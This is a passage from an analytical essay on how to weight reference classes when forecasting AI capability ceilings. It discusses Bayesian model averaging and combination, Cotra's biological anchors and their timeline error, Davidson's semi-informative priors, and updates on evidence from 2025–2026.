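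Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one reference class is right, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose one class implies a 90% chance that AI stalls near the human level on any given skill, another implies a 10% chance, and AI then stalls on 11 skills out of 20. Neither class fits this result well, but the result is 81 times more likely under the first. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian averaging therefore gives the first class nearly 99% of the weight and predicts an 89% chance of a stall on the next skill, although the observed rate suggests something close to 55%.

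Kristine Monteith and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011). Their method puts probabilities on mixtures of models instead of on single models. If *c* is one possible set of mixing weights, then

*P*(event | *D*) = Σ *P*(event | *c*, *D*) × *P*(*c* | *D*),

where the sum runs over many such sets. In the example, mixtures that give the two classes similar weights fit the record best, and the forecast comes out at about 55%. In the tests by Monteith and colleagues, combination also beat ordinary Bayesian averaging and two popular ad hoc methods. But those tests used large datasets, from which a computer can learn good mixtures. Forecasters of AI's ceiling have very little such data, so their results will mostly reflect the weights they started with.

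### How much a change in weights matters

To see how much the starting weights can matter, suppose four classes imply ceilings of 1, 4, 11 and 20 OOMs above the first AI that can automate AI research. The 11 is the middle of Forethought's published range for software. The other three are invented, because the human, animal and technological comparisons imply no such number.

| Weights on human range (1), past technologies (4), efficiency limits (11) and animal cognition (20) | Mean | Median | Chance of more than 6 OOMs |
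|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 6.8 | 4 | 40% |
| 10%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 7.4 | 4 | 40% |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 10% | 8.8 | 11 | 60% |
| 30%, 50%, 10%, 10% | 5.4 | 4 | 20% |

Moving 20 points of weight from the human range to past technologies barely matters, because both ceilings are below 6 OOMs. Moving the same 20 points to efficiency limits raises the mean by 2 OOMs and the median by 7. A forecaster who reported only the median after this second shift would seem to have changed their mind completely.

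The median jumps so far because each class gives a single number. If the classes instead give ranges of 0–2, 1–7, 6–16 and 10–30 OOMs, with every value in a range equally likely, the same change moves the median only from 5 to 8. The chance of exceeding 6 OOMs still rises from 45% to 65%. A forecaster should therefore give each class a realistic spread before worrying about its exact weight.

### Cotra's biological anchors

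Two well-known models average over reference classes in this way. Both forecast when advanced AI will arrive, not where its capability will plateau, but they show how averaging works in practice.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The estimates came from six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that runs on about ten times as much computation as a human brain. For these, Cotra used the formula

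training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*.

*F* is the computation per second of the model's experience. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one of the model's actions worked. *KP*^*α* is the number of such attempts the model must be trained on, which grows with its number of adjustable parameters, *P*. Cotra estimated *α* at about 0.8 from existing models but was very unsure about *H*, which could be anything from a second to several years. The three anchors cover short, medium and long horizons.

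The last two columns of the table show a simplified calculation of how long it would take to reach each anchor if effective compute grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's level of about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Weight | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% | 8 | 4 |
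| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 14 | 7 |
| Genome, used to estimate the number of parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 20 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 26 | 14 |
| All animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 31 | 17 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolutionary anchor is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives 17 because it uses the raw figure of 10²⁴ for a human lifetime, before Cotra's upward adjustments.

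Cotra chose the weights by judgment but gave reasons for them. The lifetime anchor got only 5% because AI needs far more examples than people do to learn a task. Cotra also reasoned that if a training run only slightly larger than those of 2020 were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore removed the computation levels that this argument made unlikely, which eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

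The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, with 2% under conservative assumptions and 45% under aggressive ones.

In his review, Alexander tried dropping the genome anchor and giving the other five weights of 20% each. Together with several changes to spending, prices and algorithmic progress, this moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of those other changes pushed the date earlier and others later, so the shift doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

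### What went wrong with the anchors

By 2026, the median of 2052 looked about twenty years too late. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, attributes most of the error to the growth of effective compute rather than to the anchors. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one would have given almost the same forecast.

Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the gain at 200%, or a tripling. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Mainly because of the underestimate of algorithmic progress, along with some smaller errors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model in 2025, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

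The calculation in the table shows why averaging couldn't fix this. Faster growth cuts the time to reach every anchor by almost half, so the weighted average falls from 20 years to 11. Moving 20 points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one reduces the average by only about 1.4 years, and moving the same weight from the short-horizon anchor to the evolutionary one changes it by four years. The real model let growth slow over time, but all its anchors still depended on the same growth forecast.

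Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress also came from a reference class, mainly a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Alexander thinks progress will instead be faster, because AlexNet's level had become easy to reach, which left less to gain than at the frontier. Cotra had averaged over six reference classes for the amount of computation, where the choice mattered little, but used essentially one for algorithmic progress, even though the choice mattered a lot there. Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

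Giving algorithmic progress a range instead of a single value would have helped. The retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such inputs. Hobbhahn had also predicted faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) doubts that the anchors deserve this much credit. Averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy estimates of the same thing, but it can hide a problem with how the estimates were made. The post gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but puts a 10% chance on the return of Christ and another 10% on aliens sharing their technology. These possibilities might cancel out, but a prime minister would still have good reason to distrust the other 80% of the forecast. The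 post raises the same concern about the evolutionary anchor, because more than 90% of its computation comes from nematode worms, which had little to do with how humans evolved.

That is a good objection to using the evolutionary anchor as an estimate, though Cotra gave it only 10% weight and it does work as a rough upper bound. But it doesn't explain the late date, because dropping that anchor would have moved the forecast earlier by much less than correcting the growth rate would have.

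### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) ignored how AI works and asked what someone should expect if they knew only how much effort had gone into developing AI and that this effort had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

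The method treats each year of research since 1956 as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success within *m* more years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* = 1, this formula is Lindy's law. With *N* = 2, it is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to predict an event when one knows only how often it has happened before. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20%, but AI's founders would also have had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson used reference classes to find a more sensible *N*.

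| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9%, or 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
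| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and considers the mathematical one the least informative, even though it has the best data. Davidson combined them by judgment, without a formula, and settled on about 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

Davidson's model averages over three ways of measuring effort. Counting in years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting researchers' work gives 8%, and counting the compute in the largest training run gives 15%. Davidson gave each a weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave about 8%, and other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%. The estimates based on researchers and compute are higher because both were growing unusually fast, so the model counts many more attempts before 2036.

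Forecasters of AI's ceiling can reuse the structure of Cotra's and Davidson's models but not their numbers. Cotra estimated the least computation that would be enough for transformative AI, not how far AI could go beyond it. Davidson also estimated the chances of reaching a milestone, after which AI could either stall or keep improving. Algorithmic progress strongly affects arrival dates but needn't affect the ceiling at all. In a ceiling forecast, the dangerous shared input is more likely to be how much capability each order of magnitude of effective compute adds. If forecasters use the same wrong rule to convert every class's estimate into capability, all their ceilings will be wrong.

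### Objections to averaging

The weights usually come from intuition. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo criticises the habit of making a few forecasts by different methods and adding them up with intuitive weights. He says this is neither what Tetlock advises nor what forecasting tournaments showed, though it is often presented as what the tournaments recommend.

Even if the weights are reasonable, people can adjust other inputs until the answer looks right. Kokotajlo recalls changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why not admit that the intuition came first, and Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed the intuition. In the comments on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten, a reader suspected that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance. The reader suggested that if the estimate of algorithmic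 progress had been right, something else would have changed to keep the date respectable.

Alexander answered that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so Cotra had little choice. The reader pointed out that Cotra later made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them simply raised the estimate of algorithmic progress. This shows that Cotra could have reached an earlier date, but not that social pressure caused the later one. Forecasters can reduce this suspicion by publishing their weights and inputs before calculating the result.

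Reference classes also tend to share errors. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of *σ* and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*).

Averaging over four reference classes halves the error if the classes' errors are independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only about 21% of the error, and adding more classes can't raise that above 29%. Errors are likely to be correlated when the same person picks all the classes, or when every class uses the same estimate of AI's current level.

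Adding classes to the list can also change the answer. With equal weights, forecasts of 90%, 50% and 1% average 47%. If a sceptic splits the last class into failed prophecies, failed utopias and failed technologies, each giving 1%, the average drops to 29% without any new evidence. The remedy is to divide the weight first between kinds of explanation, then between the classes within each kind. For instance, Cotra's three neural network anchors are versions of one idea and together hold 65% of the weight. Splitting the medium-horizon anchor into one for hours and one for days should leave that total unchanged.

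### Reporting each class separately

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by not averaging. In the example with four ceilings, the first mean is 6.8 OOMs, which doesn't match the forecast from any class. AI will stop far below that level if the human range is the right comparison, and will probably go far beyond it if efficiency limits are the right one. A government that prepared only for 6.8 OOMs might be badly prepared for either outcome.

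A commenter on the reply to Alexander faced this problem when estimating the 2025 market for carbon fibre parts in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by more than three orders of magnitude. The commenter persuaded their employer not to publish a number, and instead described several ways the market could develop and how to respond to each. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also looks beyond the average of Cotra's anchors. If AI grows at the rates Cotra estimated, companies could probably afford the computation required by some of the most demanding anchors this century, and a reader can find that important without accepting any particular weights.

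Separate forecasts are better than an average when the reference classes disagree widely and people can prepare for more than one outcome. But anyone deciding how much to spend on each kind of preparation still needs to know how likely each outcome is, and if the report omits the weights, they have to choose their own. It is better to publish the weights with the separate forecasts, so that readers can replace them if they disagree.

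### Updating the weights on evidence from 2025 and 2026

Starting weights matter less if the forecaster changes them as evidence arrives. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule, which predicts early AGI. By 2020, the years without AGI have raised the weight on "impossible" to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If the 80% instead goes to a model that gives AGI a 1/100 chance in the first year, the weight on "impossible" rises to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Using the model that was less optimistic in 1956 leads to a higher forecast in 2020 because the years without AGI are weaker evidence against that model.

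The clearest new evidence about ceilings is the series of mathematical proofs in late 2026. Suppose a forecaster had given AI a 10% chance of solving several famous open problems by then if the best humans were close to a ceiling, and a 60% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 6 to 1 against the human ceiling, and a 30% weight on that class would fall to about 7%. In the example with four ceilings, the mean rises from 6.8 to 8.7 OOMs and the chance of exceeding 6 OOMs rises from 40% to 53%. The 10% and 60% are illustrative, but anyone who gave the human ceiling substantial weight in mathematics should have lowered that weight a lot.

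For work that is hard to check, the likelihood ratio might be only 1.2, and a weight of 30% would fall to 26%. The forecaster therefore needs separate weights for the two kinds of work, or a method such as Bayesian model combination that allows different classes to fit different skills. The proofs also came from similar models within a few weeks of one another, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. Two independent results with a ratio of 6 would give a combined ratio of 36.

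METR's time horizons allow a calculation with less guesswork. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted implied a ceiling of about four hours, whereas METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a true value of 12 hours fits this estimate about 32 times better than a true value of four does, and six hours fits it about eight times better than four. A forecaster should have moved most of the weight away from that S-curve, but not from S-curves with much higher ceilings.

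The weight on Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, should also have fallen. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency would make that equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency. This is above the anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet AI has not had an economic impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If about half of the anchor's probability was below the level AI has reached, its weight should roughly halve, from 5% to between 2% and 3%. The reduction should be smaller if existing AI could transform the economy once companies have had time to adopt it.

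A surprising observation can still favour a reference class that gave it a low probability, if the competing class gave it an even lower one. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up in AI research that METR's investigation suggested by November. If Naam's comparison with other fields of research implied a 1% chance, the evidence would still favour Kokotajlo's model by a factor of up to four. But Naam doesn't seem to have published a probability, so nobody can calculate the actual ratio. Both sides could make the next update easier by publishing the probability that their preferred class gives to a further doubling of the pace of AI research.
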